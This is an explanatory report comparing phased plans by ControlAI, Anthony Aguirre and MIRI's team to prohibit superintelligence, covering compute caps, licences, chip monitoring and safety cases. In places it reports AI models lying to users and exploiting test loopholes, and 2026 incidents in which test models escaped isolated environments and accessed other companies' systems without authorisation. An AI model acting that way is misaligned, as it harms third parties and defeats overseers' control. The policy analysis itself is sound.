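# Phased plans to prohibit superintelligence and the research they depend on

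## What the plans are and the terms they use

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies say they intend to. Since 2023, a handful of advocacy and research groups have published plans to stop them and anyone else who might try. The plans run in stages, from measures that a single country could adopt soon to international institutions meant to last for decades.

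Most of the detail is in three documents. ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, contains a draft treaty. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition but does not include a plan.

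### Who wrote them, and for whom

ControlAI, a non-profit in Britain and the United States, drafts bills, makes videos and appeals directly to politicians, according to its *About Us* page. By March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, its founder Andrea Miotti reported in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one of its bills, on "artificial superintelligence security", in the UK parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, Out-Law News noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

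ControlAI's staff wrote *A Narrow Path* for policymakers. It takes the risk of human extinction as given and asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the rest. Its plan has three phases: Safety, Stability and Flourishing. The blogger starship006 (2024), an early reader, objected that the plan's safety conditions would be costly and the measures needed to meet them unpopular. ControlAI treats unpopularity as a campaigning problem. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, also from ControlAI, has two steps: design the policies, then persuade everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to the press.

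Aguirre is a physics professor who also works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. His book-like essay is about sixty pages long and explains neural networks from scratch for general readers. The chapter on how not to build the technology is only about ten pages. Aguirre also wants to stop earlier than the word "superintelligence" suggests, at AI that matches top human experts and acts on its own.

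Four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the treaty. Their ten-page main text argues for a coalition led by the US and China. An appendix sets out the agreement article by article, with commentary and precedents from existing agreements. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist, but they want a text ready for negotiators if world leaders change their minds. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was written, but warn that advances in AI could make it less so.

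### The proposals of 2023

Most of the mechanisms in these plans had already been proposed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, and a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out treaty language for a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any one model.

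A policy paper for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 combined the two ideas, the laboratory and the limit. The current version, Miotti (2025) in *Taking control*, lists one author, but the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) credits the original to Miotti and Akash Wasil. AI companies had begun to publish voluntary policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities and responding to what they found. Miotti objected that this approach presumes a system is safe until somebody shows otherwise. His paper would require companies to produce positive evidence of safety before they start, as nuclear operators must. It also proposes a "kill switch", meaning detection, alarms and the power to halt development or withdraw a model, with regular drills to find out how long a halt takes.

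The worldwide limit is also central to MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues reject a joint global project like the laboratory, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such a system safe. They mention one only as something that might be in place before states lift the restrictions.

### What counts as superintelligence

The definition at the head of this section is close to MIRI's. ControlAI instead describes systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who favour deterrence over prohibition, describe AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The US bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets the lowest threshold. It would cover AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that someone could easily modify to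 do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the "broad range" wording might cover products already on sale.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at about human level across cognitive tasks. Aguirre reserves the term for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of top human experts. A chess program that beats every person doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. He argues that the combination makes a system both able to replace people and hard to control, and that developers can build very useful tools that lack one of the three. MIRI's team wants to prohibit superintelligence, but would halt progress before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research, because superintelligence might follow quickly.

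### The argument they share

The argument is that superintelligence may come soon, nobody knows how to control it, and everyone is in danger if even one developer builds it, so governments must stop anyone from building it.

Aguirre cited forecasters who in early 2025 gave AGI, on some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress slows or levels off before 2030 for lack of data or energy, and also plausible that it accelerates dramatically.

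The claim about control rests on how developers make these systems. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, produces a model's behaviour, in the form of up to trillions of numbers that no one can read. Scher and colleagues point to failures at much easier tasks: despite developers' best efforts, users can talk models out of their rules, and models exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users. But alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people want, may improve along with the models, perhaps because AI does much of the research. MIRI's team replies that an AI strong enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust with it.

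The plans end in international agreements because, if control fails, it hardly matters whose data centre the system came from. MIRI estimates that a US pause on its own would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. The case for international agreements depends heavily on the claim that control would fail. If a builder could control its superintelligence, the rest of the world would face a very powerful rival, which is a grave but different problem.

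Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger because no reliable method predicts when a dangerous ability will appear, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police every running copy as well as the training of new ones. Many who accept the danger would still choose something short of a ban. Several people who wrote the forecast *AI 2027* now propose stretching development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance and propose a strategy based on that threat.

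The case for these plans does not require certainty of disaster. MIRI's team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, given how strictly governments treat far smaller risks in nuclear power. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if someone builds AI that can outperform humans on all tasks, so most put the chance lower. The argument would still hold at a probability much lower than 10%, and anyone who rejects it probably has to reject one of its steps.

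### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means giving the network an example, scoring its output, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The first and largest round, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. Bengio and colleagues report that it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

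Post-training is everything developers do to improve the model after the first big training run. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), and connect it to tools such as a web browser. Inference is running the finished model, such as when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Since about 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models work through a problem in many steps before answering, which uses more computation at inference. These gains complicate any plan that limits only the first big training run.

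The plans measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Aguirre puts it at 10^25 to 10^26 for leading models of early 2025. He compares this to every human on Earth doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, which would take around a billion years to reach the same total.

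FLOP/s measures hardware speed in operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and ten thousand chips would take a little over a day. Real data centres run below full speed, so the true times are longer.

A threshold is a level above which some duty applies, such as needing a licence, while a cap is a level that nobody may exceed. Under MIRI's draft, developers would need approval and monitoring above a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and training would be illegal above a cap of 10^24, which the draft calls the "Strict Threshold". Miotti recommends the same cap. Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times higher. The cap would therefore forbid new training runs on a scale that companies passed years ago.

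Chips are the usual point of control because they are the hardest ingredient of AI development to hide or copy. Someone can email an algorithm, but frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that are housed together or closely connected, and only a handful of companies make them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whose author is fairly pessimistic about restraint, still describes this supply chain as a significant source of leverage.

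Controls on hardware may be becoming less effective. Bengio and colleagues describe two techniques that reduce the need for large central facilities: distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and training spread across several sites. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, also keeps rising, so a fixed compute cap allows stronger models each year. This is why MIRI's team would restrict some research as well as hardware.

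### Where AI stood in late 2026

According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by the end of 2025, and AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The researchers judged that these systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. AI companies have since released newer models, including OpenAI's Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the companies as admitting that they may not be able to control what they release. That week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", Common Dreams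 reported.

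## What each plan would do, stage by stage

ControlAI wants each country to pass its own laws first and then build international institutions that keep those laws in place. Aguirre starts with a request from the US government to AI companies. MIRI's team starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, and its ban takes effect only at the fourth of six stages. The plans all give an order of events, but they give much less detail about what would start the sequence or how anyone would know that a stage was complete.

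### A Narrow Path

In Phase 0 (Safety), the first phase of ControlAI's plan, countries immediately create institutions and pass laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In *A Narrow Path*, a short summary of the full plan, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) expect the measures to achieve this if governments carry them out correctly.

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out what a single country would do. The country would turn its AI safety institute, the government body that studies advanced models, into an independent regulator. The regulator would license developers and large data centres, forbid certain dangerous abilities, and have the power to order a model's shutdown. If a developer broke the prohibitions, the regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges.

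Miotti explained the choice of 20 years on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a "forcing function" because it makes people ask whether the measures together would hold for that long, rather than whether each one helps a little. Governments are also slow, and new institutions and a new science take time. ControlAI estimated that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away, so the measures have to hold beyond the upper end of that range.

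This exercise is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it. To be confident that a set of laws would hold until the mid-2040s, someone has to know roughly what a given amount of computing power could produce by then. Miotti himself says that developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

One measure depends less on such a prediction, or not at all. ControlAI would limit the total computing power of any single data centre, as well as the size of any single training run. Anyone who wanted to train a much larger model would first have to smuggle in more chips, and governments could calculate in advance how many years the whole attempt would take. The nuclear equivalent is "breakout time", the time a country needs to build a weapon once it decides to cheat. Miotti says governments could impose this limit now, without new technology.

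Phase 1, Stability, deals with the danger that countries will abandon their national laws when they see rivals pressing ahead. Countries would set up an international inspectorate, similar to the one for nuclear energy, and a joint laboratory that would share its results with member states once researchers had shown them to be safe. Miotti thinks countries should agree on the policy before better monitoring equipment is available, start with in-person inspections, and add monitoring inside the chips when it is ready.

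In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of intelligence that lets them measure it and predict a system's capabilities and limits before building it. Engineers would then use that science to build "transformative" AI, which could automate a great deal of work but would remain a tool under human control. This is the last phase of ControlAI's plan, which does not include building superintelligence.

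The podcast's host, Gus Docker, was sceptical about this order, saying that inventors usually build first and theorise later, as with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI without a theory, since they are doing it, but said that they can't make it safe that way. Engineers learned from factories that exploded and planes that crashed, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone. This is a good reason to want a theory first, but Phase 2 also needs scientists to produce one in 20 years, and the argument doesn't show that they can.

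Miotti gave no test for moving from one phase to the next. He described each phase as following once the previous one had succeeded, so that humanity is first safe, then builds a stable international system, and then can turn to the science. But he also expects the 20 years to cover all of this, including the institutions and the scientific foundations, so in practice the phases would have to overlap.

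### Keep the Future Human

The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* set out four steps towards what Aguirre calls a "gate closure", a limit on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI. He offers these steps as one example of how governments could act.

The first step is a pause in which the US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies not to start any training run above 10^27 FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there. Read literally, the last group may be small, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most AI chips. The limit is ten times the top of Aguirre's range for leading models of early 2025, so the pause would probably not have interrupted any company when he proposed it, but would stop companies later, when they reached the limit.

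The US would meanwhile urge other countries to do the same, and tell them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. This condition for reversing a step is the clearest condition in any of the three plans. How well the threat works depends on the other country. A government that fears American AI has a reason to cooperate, but one that hopes to overtake the United States could refuse, use the pause to catch up, and then be in much the same race as before once the US resumed.

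The second step has a rough deadline of one year. A US agency would keep a register of all training runs above 10^25 FLOP by companies operating in the country. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, contained a weaker version of this rule, with a threshold ten times higher. Chip makers would also have to build controls into their products. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission to continue from a remote "governor" that receives data about the work. *Keep the Future Human* proposes to do all this by executive order or through an existing agency. This would be quick because it avoids Congress, but a later president could easily undo it, as happened with the 2023 order.

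In the third step, the US, China and any other country with advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an international agency. Members impose hardware rules at least as strict as the American ones. They restrict exports of high-end chips to non-members, and countries that join can get technical help managing their AI systems.

In the fourth step, chips report their use directly to the agency as well as to their owners, and member states give legal force to the limits they have agreed on. The agency can then lower the limits if better algorithms get more out of the same computation, or raise them if that seems safe. Aguirre suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard for raising them. He gives no dates for the two international steps, but the steps mostly have to come in this order, because chips can't report to an agency until both the agency and the reporting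 system exist.

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues call their sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They base it on earlier agreements between rival states, which tended to start with openness and confidence-building.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. These promises would build on the two countries' 2024 agreement restricting AI control over nuclear weapons. Both governments also begin to track chips and AI research, and researchers start work on verification.

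At the second stage, senior officials get secure lines to each other. Once a year, the two governments exchange confidential reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations of their most consequential AI systems. They do not share weights or algorithms, but they do warn each other before major training runs. Up to this point, the plan does not limit how capable a model anyone may train.

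Limits come up at the third stage, when diplomats discuss the training ban, chip monitoring and research restrictions while the two countries test ways of checking what chips are doing. The treaty takes effect only at the fourth stage. At the fifth, the world uses the time it has gained to work on alignment and on problems such as misuse, economic upheaval and concentration of power. At the sixth, it applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

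Scher and colleagues expect governments to take bigger steps as political will increases, and they don't tie any stage to a particular event or test result. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, suggests that the will might come from an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or policymakers coming to understand the danger. These are reasons why a government might act at all, but they don't help it decide whether it is ready for the next stage.

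A slow start is also hard to reconcile with the team's case against waiting. Scher and colleagues warn that delay means more chips in more places, possibly secret state facilities, and feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research. Yet companies could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages, and their governments would only have to give notice. If the early stages took even three or four years and the shorter timelines the team cites proved right, the treaty might arrive after the systems it is supposed to prevent. MIRI would presumably answer that declarations and chip tracking are achievable today and a full treaty is not. This is true, but it makes the speed of the early stages critical, and the scenario has no timetable.

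*The scramble*, a forum post from around September 2026, describes a much more hurried route. It begins when the US president calls an emergency meeting about advanced AI. There is no time to spend years building a technical bureaucracy, so officials work with what they have. The US and China reach an interim deal that relies on traditional, fairly invasive monitoring while a crash programme develops better tools. All nations then reach a durable agreement. Superintelligence is built last, and only if people want it and know how to build it safely.

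This at least has a definite starting point, though it would go much better with preparation. Scher and colleagues list work that governments could begin without a treaty, such as locating AI chips, paying for trial inspections that use satellite data, and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. Most of that work would be useful whether political will grew slowly or appeared suddenly.

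### What each stage takes for granted

The table lists the most demanding piece of knowledge or equipment that each stage relies on, and whether it was in place in late 2026.

| Stage | Measure | Knowledge or tool it assumes | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, Phase 0 | National licences and prohibitions | Advance knowledge of a general model's abilities | No |
| ControlAI, Phase 1 | International inspectorate and joint laboratory | Ways to check computing in other countries | Partly |
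| ControlAI, Phase 2 | Controllable transformative AI | A science that measures intelligence | No |
| Aguirre, step 1 | US pause above a compute limit | Estimates of a training run's size | Yes |
| Aguirre, step 2 | US registration and hardware rules | Chips that report and await permission | Partly |
| Aguirre, step 3 | International agreement and agency | National reports that others can check | Partly |
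| Aguirre, step 4 | Enforceable international limits | Secure reporting hardware worldwide | No |
| MIRI, stage 1 | Joint declaration and chip tracking | Sales records and satellite images | Yes |
| MIRI, stage 2 | Secure lines and yearly disclosures | Government knowledge of companies' systems | Partly |
| MIRI, stage 3 | Negotiated limits and trial inspections | Methods for checking chip use | Partly |
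| MIRI, stage 4 | Treaty in force | Monitoring of all large chip clusters | Partly |
| MIRI, stage 5 | Research towards safe superintelligence | Alignment methods to build on | Partly |
| MIRI, stage 6 | Safe superintelligence | A solution to alignment | No |

Many entries for checking chips are marked "partly" because inspectors could do some of the work by hand. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. It judged that rules on what happens inside data centres could be verified "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Those years would start only once the efforts began. The estimate is still more encouraging than it may sound, because the report deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. One scheme for verifying these rules would involve designing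 special-purpose equipment and installing it in the data centres.

Aguirre and MIRI's team disagree about how much controls on the chips can do in the meantime. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* suggests that software and firmware updates could bring many of the new controls to existing chips, with more robust versions in later generations. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that owners could decline to install the updates, and that a determined state could probably defeat the controls anyway. Their treaty therefore gives inspectors physical access at first and treats controls inside the chip as something still to be developed. MIRI's approach is more intrusive, but it relies less on equipment that doesn't exist yet.

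Some of the missing knowledge doesn't count against the plans. MIRI's fifth stage exists so that people can look for a solution to alignment, so it would make little sense to require one beforehand. ControlAI's plan has a harder problem, because Phase 0 needs some of the knowledge that Phase 2 is supposed to produce. *A Narrow Path* acknowledges in its introduction that nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before it exists. Yet one of the Phase 0 prohibitions covers any "unbounded" AI, meaning a system whose developer can't make a sound case that it won't use certain dangerous abilities.

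Miotti thinks this is easy enough for a program that only reads cancer scans, and possible in principle for general systems, though nobody has done it. He would accept fairly simple evidence in some cases, such as proof that a model had never seen any chemistry data. But general models learn from enormous collections of text, so few developers could prove anything like that. Until researchers developed the science, a strict regulator would have to refuse most general-purpose models, and a lenient one would approve them on evidence that ControlAI itself considers inadequate.

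### What they ban, for how long, and who goes first

The plans all call for prohibiting superintelligence, but their bans differ considerably. ControlAI would forbid superintelligence and abilities such as escaping from a controlled environment, however little computation a model used. MIRI's team would forbid large training runs and research that makes smaller ones more powerful, but would let people keep using existing models. Its cap on training computation is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's.

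*Keep the Future Human* is the most permissive of the three on paper. It would ban outright only systems above its limits on training or running. AGI below those limits would need advance approval from a national authority, and before release its developer would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed within a set bound. For now, this may have the same effect as the essay's call to stop before AGI, because no developer could honestly give that guarantee. It would be milder than that call if regulators began to accept a weaker assurance.

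Only ControlAI sets a fixed length for its prohibition. Aguirre's prohibition lasts until the international agency agrees to raise the limit. MIRI's treaty has no expiry date, and MIRI says the halt could last decades, until the dangers are under control. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, since leaders could always end it early.

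The plans also end differently. MIRI's final stage is building superintelligence, once people know how to do it safely. Miotti doubts that even a mature science could set reliable bounds on a true superintelligence, and his plan stops before building one.

Two of the plans require little sacrifice from the countries that act first. In MIRI's opening stage, the US and China would jointly make promises and keep some records. In Aguirre's plan, the US would act alone, but it would set a limit that companies had not yet reached and keep an explicit right to reverse its decision. ControlAI's plan requires the most at the outset. A country with no leading AI company could easily adopt all of Phase 0, but this would stop very little. The United States could stop much more, but it would be restricting its own companies with no assurance until Phase 1 that China would do the same.

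## Licences and forbidden capabilities

The first steps ControlAI asks a country to take are mostly three kinds of licence, plus four prohibitions that would apply to all AI systems, regardless of size. ControlAI has published American, British and general versions of the scheme, which mostly agree.

### Three licences and who grants them

A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Its application includes a detailed plan for managing the risks of building and releasing the model, including a way to shut the model down if the danger becomes unacceptable. In ControlAI's British version, the plan must match the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

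Data centres and cloud providers need a compute licence if they run above 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 100 H100s. They have to track their chips and, like banks, check who their customers are. A site of that size running at full speed would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted to finish a licensable run faster on a single site would need a licensed one. But a university could acquire a hundred chips, and the rule would also cover many sites that never train a large model.

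The application licence covers products. The developer declares what the product is for and which sector will use it. ControlAI wants this declaration so that a company can't build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one narrow use. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capabilities.

In the American version, commissioners run the regulator. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and neither party can hold much more than half the seats. A separate AI Security Board of experts sets the thresholds and can order a dangerous model or application to be shut down.

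One reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that a company ordered to shut down its own model would be slow to do so because of the cost, and suggested giving the regulator the switch. Once they exist, the chip controls proposed in *Keep the Future Human* would let the regulator stop a model by not renewing its chips' permission to run. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British government recently rejected the idea of a kill switch, and adds that such a switch would need international agreement on when to use it.

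### The four prohibitions

A model too small to need a training licence would still have to obey these rules:

- AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, which requires some way of measuring "human level".
- Nobody may develop or release an "unbounded" AI, meaning one without a robust safety case that it won't use certain dangerous capabilities.
- AI must not escape its designated environment. The regulator can also forbid access to outside systems that the developer has authorised, if it considers the access unsafe.
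- AI must not improve or develop other AI, particularly systems that humans did not write directly.

The American version accidentally reverses the rule on unbounded AI. As printed, it forbids developing a system unless the developer *cannot* make a safety case.

Enforcement would be difficult for small models. Their developers don't apply for a training licence, so the regulator might learn of a violation only from a whistleblower, an accident or its own investigation.

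### One developer's route through the system

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 rented H100s. This would take 17 days at full speed and perhaps six weeks in practice. The data centre has a compute licence and must know who its customer is. The company sends the regulator its risk plan and shutdown procedure, then waits for a training licence. It also needs a safety case, because without one the model is unbounded and therefore illegal.

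Once the model is ready, the company applies for a licence to use it in a program that summarises patients' records for hospitals. The regulator grants the licence. A second program, which drafts referral letters, is similar enough to the first to be approved automatically.

A year later the company gives the model more reinforcement learning, plus tools that let it work unsupervised for hours, booking appointments and ordering supplies. The model can now do much more, so the company needs a new licence, and presumably a new safety case. But the extra training may have used only a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, and ControlAI doesn't define a significant upgrade or say who decides whether one has happened. A company that decided for itself would be tempted to call the change minor.

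Other industries have a similar rule. In *Safety requirements*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority requires space operators to keep their safety cases under review and tell the regulator about material changes. This rule also relies on the operator's judgement, but rocket engineers have a much better idea of which changes are material than AI developers do.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre's standards depend mainly on what a system can do. *Keep the Future Human* sorts systems into five risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and adds a compute limit at the top.

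| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case keeping the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing that limit, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and other requirements |
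| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A self-driving car is strong in autonomy. GPT-4 is strong in generality but not in autonomy, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not in generality. These distinctions let Aguirre spare useful specialised systems, however much computation they took to train, up to the cap. But ControlAI would require a training licence for a very large protein model, just as it would for a chatbot.

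Developers have to register or seek approval before training, when they don't yet know what the system will be able to do. A company might register a run expecting RT-2, end up with RT-3, and have trained an AGI without the necessary approval. But the company does know in advance roughly how much computation it will use. This is a good argument for using training compute to identify the models that deserve regulators' attention, an approach that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) discusses.

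### What a licensing body could have done in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup gave the model internet access. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the Anthropic incidents to a similar mistake, a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, rather than to a deliberate escape.

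ControlAI's breakout ban would probably cover all of these, since it applies to access to outside systems as well as to escapes. The consequences would depend on which version a country adopted. The American and British versions prohibit AI from escaping, which would have made the companies answerable for what happened. ControlAI's general version prohibits AI that is able to escape, so it would arguably have made the models themselves illegal, even if the companies had caught them in time.

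A licensing body might well have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Inspectors can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and a regulator that reviewed companies' plans for development as well as release would have had reason to do so. The OpenAI incident would have been harder to prevent, because the environment was supposed to be isolated and inspectors who knew less about the models than OpenAI did could easily have approved it. The regulator could have ordered a shutdown once it found out, but by then the models might already have been inside other companies' systems.

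A ban on models able to escape would also cover a lot of existing AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection to the US bill, arguing that AI already in use has the prohibited traits by the sponsors' own account. Supporters could reply that models which break into other companies' systems *should* be illegal, but that is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that ControlAI's draft American bill would let other AI development continue.

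ControlAI's British bill is narrower than its licensing scheme. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can subvert or sidestep the human authorities. The models in the July incident probably wouldn't meet that definition. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources or inputs that could contribute to superintelligence, so its reach depends heavily on what the government counts as a precursor.

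### Whether anyone can write the safety case

Safety cases come from older industries. *Permissioning and licensing*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists acceptance of a safety case among the permissions that some hazardous work needs before it can start. Operators of offshore oil and gas installations prepare safety cases.

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four categories. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on the safeguards around the system. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even where it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

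An inability argument is probably the easiest to defend, at least for narrow programs like Miotti's scan reader. A company whose model has already broken into someone else's network can't use that argument to satisfy the breakout ban. It could make a control argument, but it would have to explain why its next container will hold after the last one failed. Trustworthiness is even harder to defend, because a model may behave differently outside a test. Deference has the same problem, since it depends on trusting the AI that does the judging.

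How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to show that a system is "safe enough", meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk. A regulator applying that standard might accept a mixture of arguments that leaves some doubt. ControlAI asks for a robust case, which the developers of leading general-purpose models probably can't yet provide.

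### Regulating companies instead, and trusting the regulator

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. The rules would cover companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products change quickly.

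Their main evidence is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a vetoed California bill. They also ask whether training computation should include runs that fail and restart, or the computation one model uses to generate data for another. Companies could exploit unclear answers to stay just under a threshold. *Keep the Future Human* answers some of these questions by counting the computation used to prepare data and excluding discarded trial models.

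The 2026 incidents had more to do with how companies ran their tests than with the size of any training run, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. But if the aim is to stop everyone from building superintelligence, a spending threshold could miss a small company with a much cheaper method, or a group that had stolen a model. The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that their threshold is compatible with anything from light to strict requirements, so a government could require large companies to hold the licences ControlAI proposes and still apply the prohibitions to everybody.

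Either way, the regulator has to be good at its job. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the US government's lack of technical expertise. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* warns that a few approved companies would gain too much power, including over what people can say with AI. It treats the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests.

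ControlAI's proposed bipartisan commission and expert board partly address this problem. ControlAI also suggests that companies' fees could fund the regulator, as they help fund the US Food and Drug Administration. This is less reassuring, because a regulator that refused licences to most general-purpose models might soon have too few companies paying fees, and so would have a financial reason to be lenient. Congress could avoid this by funding the regulator from general taxation.

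### Laws and bills in late 2026

The EU AI Act uses the same 10^25 FLOP threshold as ControlAI, but a developer above it doesn't need a licence and instead has duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach in Australia. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

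California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that impose duties on AI developers but don't forbid any level of capability. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in Congress in September 2026, would stop anyone training or modifying systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and MeriTalk reports that courts could force a company to dissolve. The House bill covers AI that surpasses humans "across most fields", which is narrower than the wording in the sponsors' summary. *70 UK lawmakers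 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support ControlAI's bill, but that the government said it was not the right approach.

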